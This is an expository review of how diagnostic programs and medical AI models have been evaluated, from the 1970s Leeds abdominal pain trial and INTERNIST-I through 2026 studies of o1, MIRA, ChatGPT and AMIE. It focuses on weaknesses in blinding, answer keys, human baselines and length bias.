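A program built on how common diseases and symptoms are in one town could do worse in another, where those frequencies may differ. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a trial in eight centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The trial compared periods before and after each centre got the computer. The doctors' initial diagnoses were right 45.6% of the time in the first period and 65.3% in the second. The share of appendicitis patients whose appendix burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, operations that found nothing fell by almost half, and mortality fell by 22%.

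These figures are for doctors who had the program's help, so they are closer to what a hospital needs to know than the program's own score. They are also harder to interpret, because nobody was blinded and other changes between the two periods could have affected the results.

In a follow-up report on the Leeds trial, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks describe how the surgeons themselves improved while it was running. The proportion of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, then drifted back towards the old level after the trial closed in August 1972. In 1971, at least, the surgeons did not see the program's diagnosis in time to act on it. De Dombal and his colleagues suggest that the surgeons benefited from constant feedback and from having to record their findings in the form the computer required. Some of the gain in the eight centres may therefore have come from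 better note-taking and feedback, which a hospital could have introduced without the program's calculations.

The first Leeds study also covered only patients whom another doctor had already decided to admit. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, ran the test on patients arriving at the emergency department. Over 13 months they recorded 1,537 patients and excluded 341 because the pain had lasted more than a week, had come from another identifiable condition or had gone by the time they attended. That left 1,196 patients for the doctors and the program to diagnose. So 22% of the patients recorded as arriving with acute abdominal pain were outside the scope of the test, and someone had to identify them first.

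### INTERNIST-I and the published hard cases

A group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-I during the 1970s to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. The clinician Jack Myers and his students wrote profiles of more than 500 diseases, which took about 15 person-years. Each profile listed the findings that occur in the disease, with ratings for how strongly each finding suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease have it. A third rating recorded how important it is to explain a finding, whatever the disease. The ratings were expert judgments because the medical literature contained no real counts for most findings.

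The program turned the ratings into points. It added 80 points to a disease's score for a finding that by itself proves the disease. It subtracted 30 if the patient lacked a finding that nearly everyone with the disease has, and up to 40 for an important finding that the disease could not explain. The program accepted the leading diagnosis once it was 90 points ahead of the next disease that accounted for much the same findings. It then set aside everything the accepted disease explained and started again on what was left, so one patient could receive several diagnoses.

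Miller, Pople and Myers tested the diagnosis program INTERNIST-1 on clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, 1982). In these teaching exercises, an expert called the discussant reasons through the written record of a difficult case, and a pathologist then reveals what the patient had. The team took the first 42 cases of 1969, a year they had not used while developing the program. They read the published answers and dropped every case with a major diagnosis that was missing from the program's profiles, which left 19 cases.

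Miller and colleagues defended this as the only fair test, since the program could never name a disease it had no profile for. They estimated that it covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, so it would cover all three diagnoses in a three-diagnosis case about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed). But a doctor with a new patient can't look up the answer to see whether the program covers it. The Leeds team had faced the same problem on a smaller scale and counted patients with diseases outside their program's coverage as failures. By that rule, INTERNIST-I would have failed at least partly on 23 of the 42 cases because of missing profiles. The published scores measure how well it reasoned about diseases it had profiles for, which is a narrower ability than diagnosis in internal medicine.

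The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses between them. Stating a diagnosis firmly or putting it first in a list of possibilities counted as getting it right.

| | INTERNIST-I | Treating clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, first in a list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnosis, stated firmly | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnosis, first in a list | 6 | 5 | 2 |

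The program missed three more diagnoses than the treating clinicians and ten more than the discussants. With only 19 patients, the gap of three is too small to separate the program from the clinicians. Its firm diagnoses were right about as often as theirs and the discussants', at 17 of 22 (77%), compared with 23 of 31 for the clinicians (74%) and 29 of 40 for the discussants (73%). The discussants were ahead because they made far more firm diagnoses, with about the same accuracy.

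The clinicians had a somewhat different task from the program and the discussants, because they treated a real patient as the illness unfolded, while the others worked from an account written afterwards. The program also had an advantage of about a decade, since its developers were still compiling its profiles long after the doctors gave their opinions in 1969.

Blinding was weak. The discussants did not know the pathologist's findings, but the project members who selected the cases did, and Miller and colleagues describe no step that kept the answers from whoever entered the cases into the program. Entering a case took judgment, because the person at the terminal had to translate it into a vocabulary of some 3,550 terms and then answer the program's questions. The team also decided which diagnoses counted as major. As precautions, they gave the program only what the published case reported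 before the pathology, and they left its knowledge unchanged throughout.

The team's review of the program's individual errors was probably the most useful part of the exercise. The most common error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, INTERNIST-I attributed a patient's low potassium to the brain disturbance that liver failure can produce. Low potassium can help bring on that disturbance, so the program should have searched for what had lowered the potassium. The program also had no way to represent time, so it did not record the order in which symptoms had appeared.

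Miller and colleagues wrote that the program "does not yet possess sufficient reliability for clinical application". They added that nobody should use conference cases to validate a program for the clinic, however well it did on them. They called for a trial on new patients that would measure accuracy, cost and danger to the patient.

### Four commercial programs and the experts' list

By the early 1990s doctors could buy diagnosis programs. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (1994), Berner, Webster and colleagues tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, which grew out of INTERNIST-I. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients. As a group, they wrote a ranked list of reasonable diagnoses for each case. Researchers have since reused some of the cases to test language models.

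That gave the study two reference standards, the correct diagnosis and the experts' opinion of what a good doctor ought to consider. The programs scored between 52% and 71% on the first and did much worse on the second. Only 19% to 37% of their suggestions were relevant, and they left out most of what the experts had listed. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a later systematic review, reports that Meditel covered 39% of the experts' list, DXplain 38%, QMR 30% and Iliad 27%.

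But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant when they saw them. This complicates using the experts' list as the standard. Suppose the experts list six diagnoses and a program lists ten, two of which match. Measured against the list, the other eight are mistakes. If the experts then accept two of those eight, the program has four good suggestions, and the experts' own list covered six of eight reasonable diagnoses. The standard also depends on how many programs are in the study, since four programs can remind the experts of more diagnoses than one can.

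The revised list isn't clearly the right standard either. Agreeing that a diagnosis is worth considering is much easier than thinking of it, and a generous expert could accept many suggestions. The programs could not have influenced the original list, because the experts wrote it without their help. Blinding the second stage would have been difficult, because even if nobody told the experts where a suggestion came from, they could recognise any diagnosis missing from their own list.

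Like the first two MYCIN studies, the study had no separate human baseline, so it could not show whether the best score, 71%, was good for cases this hard. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. That is sensible advice, but it means the programs' usefulness depends on a skill the study did not test.

### Patients who never get a confirmed answer

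Every patient in the INTERNIST-I test had at least one disease that a pathologist could confirm, whereas half the patients in Leeds had no disease that anyone could find. A program that always named a serious disease could do well on the first group but would lead to needless surgery for many in the second. A test restricted to confirmed cases excludes the patients who would reveal this fault.

A correct diagnosis also doesn't settle the treatment. If a patient has a 30% chance of appendicitis, the surgeon still has to decide whether to operate now or wait until morning, and two good surgeons may differ. Accuracy scores don't measure that decision. They also count every wrong diagnosis as one error, so sending home a patient with a burst ulcer lowers the score no more than operating on someone with a stomach upset. The MYCIN judges could take such consequences into account, but they agreed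 with each other only slightly more often than would be expected by chance.

When no single test can settle a diagnosis, medical researchers can have a group of experts review everything that eventually became known about the patient and agree on a final diagnosis. Bertens and colleagues reviewed studies that used such panels and found that most had three members or fewer. Only 31% of the studies kept the result of the method under test from the panel. In the rest, that result could have influenced the diagnosis it was being checked against.

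Published cases have a further bias, because their authors wrote them after learning the answer. An author who knows that a patient had a rare infection will remember to mention the trip abroad and will leave out much that turned out not to matter. The doctor who first saw that patient had to decide what to ask without knowing the diagnosis. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* found that diagnosis programs did best on case reports, and warned that such reports reflect a patient's first visit only to a very limited extent.

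Researchers still use conference cases, partly because they come with an answer. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* used them to test AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and again used expert opinion alongside the pathologist's answer. Nineteen specialists read the full reports, wrote their own lists of five to ten diagnoses and then rated the lists from AMIE and the doctors. Only one specialist reviewed each case, so the study could not measure how much specialists agree with each other. A language model may also have been trained on published cases and their answers, a problem INTERNIST-I's developers did not have.

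*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025) used 36 unpublished cases to compare DXplain, by then several decades old, with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, two language models that newer ones have since replaced. Without laboratory results, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 20 cases and the language models in 15 and 14, a difference that could be due to chance. Three physicians also went through some of the cases and picked out the findings likely to matter for the diagnosis. All three chose the same finding only 20% of the time, and half of the findings on their combined list were chosen by only one physician.

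## Second opinions on emergency room patients, 2026

Published cases are written with hindsight, and a language model may have read them in training. Private hospital records largely avoid both problems. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the notes on 76 emergency room patients to two language models and two physicians and asked each for a list of possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them.

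Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes one of the patients, who had a blood clot in the lungs and improved at first, then got worse. The medical team suspected the medication wasn't working. The AI model correctly pointed instead to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

### Three sets of notes for each patient

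*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the article, explains the method in more detail. The team randomly picked 80 emergency room patients from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston teaching hospital. All 80 had been admitted to a general medical ward or to medical intensive care. The team couldn't retrieve one record, so the preprint covers 79 patients, while the final article covers 76. Dropping those three patients changed each score by about three percentage points at most and did not change the ranking.

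The team took notes from three points in each patient's visit:

1. At triage, where a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor, the notes gave age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, and the nurse's comments and presumptive diagnosis.
2. After the emergency physician's assessment, they added the patient's history, the examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the physician's own reasoning.
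3. On admission, they added the ward or intensive care team's note, with its assessment and plan.

At each stage, two OpenAI models and two board-certified internists (specialists in general adult medicine) each listed up to five diagnoses in order. The models were o1, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, and the older GPT-4o. None of the four met the patient, asked a question or ordered a test. From the second stage on, the notes included the treating doctors' thinking, so all four gave their second opinions after reading the first.

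### Making the lists look alike

People and language models write diagnosis lists differently, so the team standardised the style of every list in the same way. A program extracted the diagnoses from each answer. A language model running on the team's own computers then spelled out abbreviations, such as changing "PE" to "pulmonary embolism". Finally, the team put the diagnoses back into a ranked list of no more than five.

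Rewriting can change the meaning of an answer, so an emergency physician on the team compared 100 of the rewritten lists with the originals. The meaning was the same in 99 of them. In the other, the software had turned the diagnoses into a list of follow-up tests, and the team corrected it by hand.

The judges saw no explanations, so they could not credit good reasoning or notice when a producer had reached the right diagnosis for a bad reason. This is a small drawback for a comparison of diagnoses alone. The judges had little more information than the drug names and doses that MYCIN's judges saw.

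To check whether the blinding worked, the judges marked each list as human, AI or "can't tell". One judge answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. The other answered "can't tell" for 94.4% and guessed correctly for 3.1%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding succeeded, which is clearly true for most of the lists.

The first judge, however, guessed the source of about 150 of the 912 lists and was right on about 139, or 93%. The second judge guessed on about 51 and was right on 28, which is close to chance. Something in the lists must sometimes have revealed the source to the first judge. The "can't tell" option could also have hidden weaker hunches, so making the judges guess every time would have been a stricter check. This leaves some room for bias, but not much, because the first judge recognised only 15% of the lists and the two judges had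 to agree on every final score.

### How often the right diagnosis was on the list

The judges scored each list from 0 to 5 on a scale called the Bond score. A 5 means the list contains the exact diagnosis, and a 4 means it contains something very close. The table shows how many of the 76 patients had a list that scored 4 or 5.

| Notes available | o1 | Internist 1 | Internist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
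| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| On admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

These figures count a diagnosis wherever it appears on the list. o1 did better than GPT-4o overall. It also did better than both internists at every stage, though Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two.

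At triage, o1 succeeded with nine more patients than the better internist. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two patients, while the internists differed from each other by seven. Two internists are too few to represent the profession, and o1's lead over another pair could have been much larger or absent. The MYCIN study had five faculty specialists, and their scores varied widely.

The gap may have narrowed for several reasons. Internists routinely assess newly admitted patients but don't ordinarily do triage. A model with wide medical knowledge may also have its greatest advantage when there are few facts to narrow the possibilities. By the third stage, the notes also included the admitting team's assessment, which would tend to make all the lists more similar. The experiment changed all these conditions at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

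The two judges gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists (54%), with a kappa of 0.51. The team probably used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, as it did in its other experiments. Under the basic formula, these figures would mean that the judges' expected rate of chance agreement was only 7%, which is hardly possible when most lists scored 4 or 5. Disagreements between 4 and 5 did not affect the result, because both scores counted as a success. A disagreement between 3 and 4 could change it, and the article does not say how many there were. The judges, who were colleagues, settled the 415 lists they disagreed on by discussion.

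### The judges also wrote the answer key

Those two colleagues were Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, both internists at the hospital. According to the early version by Brodeur and colleagues, Kanjee and Rodman had also set the reference standard. Each read every patient's full record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis. They then met to resolve their differences. Later they graded the four producers' lists against the agreed diagnoses.

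One advantage of this arrangement is that the two doctors had read the whole record, so they were best placed to recognise a near miss. The description also suggests that they recorded the final diagnoses before the models received the notes, in which case the lists could not have influenced the standard. Most of the diagnostic studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed lacked this safeguard.

The weakness is that nobody else could catch a mistake in the answer key. If the two doctors decided that a breathless patient had pneumonia when the real cause was heart failure, they would have given a low score to any list that named only heart failure. A separate group of judges might have questioned the key. Such errors would usually hurt all four producers, which makes differences between them harder to see without favoring any one of them, but they also make the absolute scores less certain.

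Both judges also had a stake in the result. Kanjee is the paper's third author, and Rodman is one of its three senior authors and helped conceive the study. Blinding was the main protection against any bias in the model's favor, so the first judge's 139 correct guesses matter. With little extra work, the team could have asked an outside physician to score a sample of the lists again to find out whether the scores depended on who gave them.

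The early version described the model's abilities as "superhuman" in its title and conclusions, but the word does not appear in the *Science* article.

### What emergency doctors do

Several news outlets reported that AI had beaten emergency room doctors. Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, pointed out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that the study hadn't tested any emergency room doctors. NPR corrected its story, and TechCrunch changed its headline.

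Panthagani's more important objection was to the task. An emergency doctor first needs to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. If the doctor can list only five diagnoses for a patient with chest pain, they will fill the list with dangerous possibilities such as a heart attack, even when heartburn is more likely. If the final diagnosis is heartburn, the list scores badly even though the doctor did the right thing. Panthagani would rather know how often a system misses a deadly condition.

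The article does not report that figure for the emergency room experiment, but it includes a similar measure for 18 teaching cases. The team calculated the share of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that appeared on each list at triage. The median for o1-preview, an early release of o1, was 92%, not significantly higher than the scores of senior physicians, trainees or the older model GPT-4. So the model's higher overall accuracy may not mean it makes fewer of the errors that emergency doctors most want to avoid, although 18 cases are too few to rule out a real difference.

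The team also sampled only patients the hospital admitted, leaving out those who went home or to a surgical ward. An AI system that gave opinions on all arrivals would see many people with nothing seriously wrong, and the study cannot show how often o1 would have alarmed them or sent them for needless tests.

Unlike the MYCIN and Leeds teams, the Boston team did not score the doctors who had treated the patients. A second opinion is useful when it corrects the first, as in the lupus case. To measure how useful o1's opinions were, the team would have had to count how often o1 named the right diagnosis when the treating doctors had missed it, and how often it would have led them away from a correct one.

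Independent scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* mostly praised the research. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation "exemplary", citing its blinded comparisons and many physician baselines. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the team had not analysed where the model failed. A good average would hide it if the model's errors were concentrated among, for example, elderly patients or people who do not speak English, as they might be.

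Brodeur and colleagues accept much of this. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and say that emergency room decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Rodman said the main finding was that the models' diagnostic skill on written test cases carried over to real clinical data. He did not think this meant that installing such a model would improve care. He suggested using models to spot cases where a doctor may be heading in the wrong direction. In Michigan Public's report, he also doubted that the model would have done as well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital.

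The study also tested an old model, o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024 and had replaced with newer models well before the article appeared. A current model would probably score higher on the same 76 patients, so the study's figures are a poor guide to the limits of AI diagnosis today. Testing a newer model would not resolve the questions about the judges, the human baseline and the missing patients.

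### The other five experiments

The article's other experiments tested o1-preview on written cases. On 143 conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3% of the time. On 20 teaching cases, 78 of its 80 write-ups received full marks for clinical reasoning, compared with 28 of 80 by senior physicians. On five cases about managing patients, the median score was 89% for the model, 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using ordinary reference sources. On six cases from the 1994 study of diagnosis programs, the model scored 97% and physicians with ordinary sources 74%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). In the last experiment, o1-preview was modestly better than GPT-4 at estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test result, and the estimates of 553 practitioners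 varied far more than either model's.

In all five experiments, the physicians' results came from earlier studies. Such *historical controls* avoid the need to recruit new participants, but different people may have marked the two sets of answers. In the management experiment, two physicians marked the model's answers, while the comparison physicians' scores came from the earlier trial. The two markers saw only the model's answers, so they presumably knew a model had written them. None of these comparisons was blinded as well as the emergency room experiment.

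*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science* about the study, adds that some of the marking schemes reward long answers. One management question, about a patient losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for needless tests. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. In one of the conference cases, about a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the judges still rated the plan "helpful". A hospital would prefer a doctor who orders only the three or four tests that matter, but that doctor would earn fewer points under such a scheme.

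The limit of five diagnoses made the emergency room experiment much less open to this criticism, though an internist who stopped at two or three would still have been at a disadvantage. This is another reason to give the experiment's modest gaps more weight than the widely quoted 89% and 34%. The claim in the article's abstract that the model outperformed the physicians in all experiments overstates the results on the 1994 cases and on the diagnoses a doctor must not miss.

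### MIRA, which chooses its own tests

o1 read notes that other people had already collected. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested a system that has to collect the information itself. MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record system. It starts with the patient's main complaint, questions the patient by text, orders tests, reads the results, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment. It runs on GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning. The patient is a second language model, which answers from the history in a real patient's record.

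Those records also came from Beth Israel Deaconess, from 2008 to 2019. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly. Four board-certified German physicians, who worked through the same cases with the same tools, diagnosed 78.1% correctly. A second group of six physicians, four of them still in training, diagnosed 71.1% correctly. Each physician in a group took a different share of the cases, so the results can't show how much two physicians would have differed on the same patient.

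The study measures more of a doctor's work than the Boston experiment, but a language model, not a blinded expert panel, judged whether each diagnosis matched the one the hospital recorded. Ferber and colleagues had a physician check 200 of these judgements without knowing the source of the answers, and the physician agreed with the AI judge on 96.5%. In 37 patients with both a MIRA diagnosis and a human one, the check found no sign that the AI judge favoured either side. This is reassuring for a simple matching task, though 37 patients could reveal only a strong preference.

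The range of problems was also much narrower. Every patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pancreatitis or a urinary infection. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), which *Nature* published with the paper, one referee objected that the team had removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous. In response, the published paper states that two reviewers excluded 26 of 600 cases only because essential information, such as a chest scan from another hospital, was missing from the record. But the team had already restricted the sample to patients who arrived with one of the eight conditions and left with the same main diagnosis, a filter the Boston team did not apply to its random sample.

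Referees also complained that the original group of six contained no emergency specialists and was too junior to support a claim about physicians in general. The published paper adds the four board-certified physicians and notes that Germany has no separate specialty of emergency medicine. Referees also objected to the scoring of patients' usual medicines, on which the first draft gave MIRA 94.6% and the physicians 5.1%. Most doctors would write "continue home meds", which the scoring counted as matching none of the drugs.

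The same kind of problem may affect the comparison of diagnoses. The real patients had received about 36 different blood measurements each. MIRA requested 51.1% of these, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. Xing, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), points out that the extra information could explain MIRA's higher accuracy. That alone wouldn't make the comparison unfair, because choosing the right tests is part of a doctor's skill. But the physicians chose tests from checkboxes, and the team deliberately left out the bundles that let a hospital doctor order a full blood count in one step. Ticking dozens of boxes is tedious for a person but not for a program, so the physicians' low figure may reflect the ordering interface more than their judgment.

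How many tests MIRA requests also depends on its underlying model. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested a second version of the design with newer models on 546 cases. This version requested 43.9% of the recorded blood tests with Claude Sonnet 5 and 35.7% with GLM-5.

The MIRA team examined patients who could safely go home, a group the Boston study left out. Every patient in the main test had needed a hospital bed, and a referee asked about patients who did not. Ferber and colleagues built 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, using standard clinical scores to decide who needed admission. A modified version of MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed it and 9 of the 42 who did not.

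## ChatGPT and AMIE against doctors in text conversations

The judges in the Boston emergency room study read short lists of diagnoses. Patients who ask questions need answers in sentences, and judges of those answers may respond to length and tone as well as medical content.

### ChatGPT on a public forum

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They took their questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators verify the credentials of health professionals. They randomly selected 195 questions from October 2022, each answered by a different doctor. On 22 and 23 December, they put the same questions to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier.

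Five health professionals judged the replies, three for each question. They saw each question with its two replies in random order, without phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". They chose the better reply, could not call a tie, and rated both replies from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 comparisons. On the judges' average ratings, 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies were good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors', and 45.1% were empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

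The doctors were a weak human baseline. They were volunteers replying publicly to strangers on Reddit, without the patients' records, and a quarter of their replies had 17 words or fewer. The judges rated 27.2% of the doctors' replies less than acceptable, which would be alarming in a clinic but is less surprising for free online advice. Replies from the same source also did badly in a later evaluation of newer models, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. Its assessors approved of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers more than 90% of the time in nine of ten areas. For replies tagged on Reddit as a physician's, at least 45% of the ratings were unfavourable in nine of the ten. Even a wide lead over doctors on Reddit doesn't show that a chatbot is better than a doctor who knows the patient and is being paid to answer.

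All five judges in the ChatGPT study co-authored the paper. They did not check the replies specifically for accuracy or invented facts, though they could take errors into account when rating quality. Ayers and colleagues averaged the judges' scores and gave no separate figure for how much the judges agreed.

### How length and tone can decide a comparison

ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. A difference that large can affect a blinded comparison because judges may prefer longer replies, which look more thorough or suggest more effort. Length can also reveal which reply came from the machine, as it may have done in the German study of medicines advice.

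In the forum study, the judges preferred ChatGPT less often when the doctors' replies were longer. They preferred it in 78.6% of all comparisons, but in 71.4% of those with the longer half of the doctors' replies and 62.0% of those with the longest quarter. The first two figures imply that they preferred it in about 86% of comparisons with the shorter half. Many of the doctors' replies in the longest quarter were still much shorter than ChatGPT's, since that quarter began at only 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how briefly the doctors wrote. The trend doesn't prove that the judges were biased, since a longer reply usually contains more advice.

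Tone could also outweigh content. One question came from a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar. The doctor listed eight warning signs and told the runner to rush to the emergency room if any of them appeared in the next 24 hours. ChatGPT gave a similar list with more explanation and a gentler manner. The judges rated the doctor's information slightly higher, at 4.67 against 4.33, but all three preferred ChatGPT's reply, which they rated 4.67 for empathy against 2.33 for the doctor's.

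Several computer scientists raised these problems when the study appeared, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*. Mirella Lapata of the University of Edinburgh said that without controlling for length, nobody could know whether the judges had rated style or content. James Davenport of the University of Bath thought length and style must have made the source obvious in practice. He also thought the doctor's answer about a swallowed toothpick was more accurate than ChatGPT's, though all three judges preferred the chatbot. The doctor wrote that the toothpick had probably passed into the intestines, while ChatGPT wrote that a person without symptoms could safely assume it had already passed through the digestive system.

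Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London objected to asking judges "Which response is better?" Judges given that question have no guidance on how to weigh a missing warning against a cold manner, so two judges could assess different things without knowing it. In a letter to the journal, *Machine-Made Empathy?* (2023), Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi pointed out that the doctors were writing in the usual style of a social network. They suggested that the results might have been more comparable if the researchers had told ChatGPT to write like a Reddit user.

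ChatGPT's warm tone is a flaw in the comparison if the study is meant to show that it knows as much medicine as a doctor, but not if the study is meant to show that it writes good replies to worried people. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports the same overall result with a large group of online participants and lists what the chatbot did differently. It reassured people that their worries were reasonable, praised them for seeking help, organised its answers more clearly and seemed less hurried, all of which many patients would want from a doctor.

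Participants in that study also rated a reply as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written it, whoever the real author was. The highest empathy ratings went to chatbot replies labelled as a physician's. If the forum study's judges shared this bias, recognising ChatGPT would have lowered its empathy scores, and Davenport's objection would make ChatGPT's win more impressive. They may not have shared it, because they were health professionals and co-authors of a paper about what chatbots could do. The direct effect of length on preference is a more serious problem than recognition.

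### Tests that controlled for length

*Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (Chen, Parsa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a limit on length. Three chatbots answered 200 questions about cancer from the same forum. According to AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots deemed ‘empathetic’ to cancer patients*, the researchers told the chatbots to write no more than 125 words, the average length of the doctors' replies. Six oncology physicians, working in two teams, still rated all three chatbots' answers higher in quality than the doctors'.

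The study makes it unlikely that length alone explained ChatGPT's win in 2023, but it controlled for length only partially. The 125-word limit matched the doctors' average, so a doctor's 30-word reply could still be compared with a 125-word reply from the chatbot. A stricter test would give the chatbot a separate limit for each question.

In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) tested whether people could recognise a chatbot's answers, but did not ask which answers were better. They took ten patients' questions from medical records and asked ChatGPT to answer each in about as many words as the human provider had used. They deleted ChatGPT's advice to consult a health care provider and corrected typing errors in the human answers. They then told 392 members of the public that five of the ten answers they would see came from a chatbot, and paid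 them extra for correct guesses. Participants correctly identified about 65% of each kind of answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For individual questions, the figure ranged from 49% to 86%.

Matching the length of answers does not fully hide their source. It probably helps a good deal, since the judges of the German medicines advice recognised nearly every chatbot reply when the lengths differed. But those judges were professionals reading different questions, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the difference in recognition came from length. All ten human answers in the American study also came from one provider, whose style may have been unusually easy or hard to recognise.

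### HealthBench and written criteria

The question "which is better?" is vague, and one way to make it more precise is to list the separate requirements of a good answer. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations for which 262 physicians helped write the marking criteria. A criterion might be that the answer tells a person with certain symptoms to go to hospital at once. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against the criteria.

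To check whether GPT-4.1 marked as a physician would, the developers had physicians apply some of the same criteria. They then compared each physician's verdicts, and the model's, with those of other physicians. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians more than the average physician did in five of the seven conversation themes. This result reflects disagreement among the physicians as well as the model's skill, since the model could not have exceeded the average physician if the physicians had all given the same verdicts.

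Written criteria therefore make it clearer what the judges are deciding, but two physicians can still read the same criterion and the same answer and disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines that disagreement. An answer also gets no credit for a good idea that nobody thought to include in the criteria. The diagnosis programs tested against an experts' list in 1994 had the same problem.

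### AMIE takes a clinical examination

A forum reply is a single message, but doctors usually have to ask questions before they can give advice. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether Google's AMIE could do this as well as doctors can. They built AMIE on PaLM 2, an older Google language model, and trained it on medical questions, transcripts of real consultations, and simulated consultations in which AMIE played the doctor, the patient and a critic who told the doctor how to improve.

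The test copied the *objective structured clinical examination*, or OSCE, which medical schools use to assess practical skills. Candidates move between timed stations, often 8 to 12 of them. At each station an actor plays a patient with a scripted illness, and an examiner with a marking scheme watches the candidate take a history or make a diagnosis. Every candidate meets the same patients, so no one scores higher because of easier cases.

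Of the 159 scenarios, 75 came from an examination centre attached to a medical school in India, 70 from a similar centre in Canada, and 14 from sample cases for the British exam for hospital physicians. Each scenario came with the correct diagnosis, a list of other acceptable diagnoses, and guidance such as which tests to order. Professional examination writers therefore produced most of the answer key, which avoids the Boston study's problem of having the judges write it. The scenarios covered heart, lung, digestive and neurological diseases, general internal medicine, urology, obstetrics and gynaecology, but not paediatrics or psychiatry.

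Twenty primary care doctors took part, ten in each country, with a median of seven years' experience after training. Twenty actors played the patients. Each simulated patient had two typed conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order. Nobody told the actors which was which, and both AMIE and the doctors were instructed not to say whether they were human. After each conversation, AMIE or the doctor listed three to ten possible diagnoses and filled in a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up.

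The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, so they knew more medicine than most patients do. The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* acknowledges that they may have described their symptoms in a clearer order and in more clinical detail than real patients would. That would make the consultations easier than real ones for both AMIE and the doctors.

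Specialists in the relevant field then judged the transcripts and the plans. The study used 33 of them, three for each scenario, and the same three rated both AMIE and the doctor without being told which was which. They had the answer key in front of them. The actors also rated each conversation they had taken part in. The rating scales came from several places:

| Source of the scale | What it covers | Who used it |
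|---|---|---|
| British exam for hospital physicians | History-taking, explanation, clinical judgement, empathy | Specialists (16 items); actors (some items) |
| Published review of good communication with patients | Six functions, such as building a relationship and responding to emotions | Specialists (6 items); actors (a checklist on the relationship) |
| The study's own scale | Diagnosis, tests, treatment, follow-up, invented information | Specialists (10 items) |
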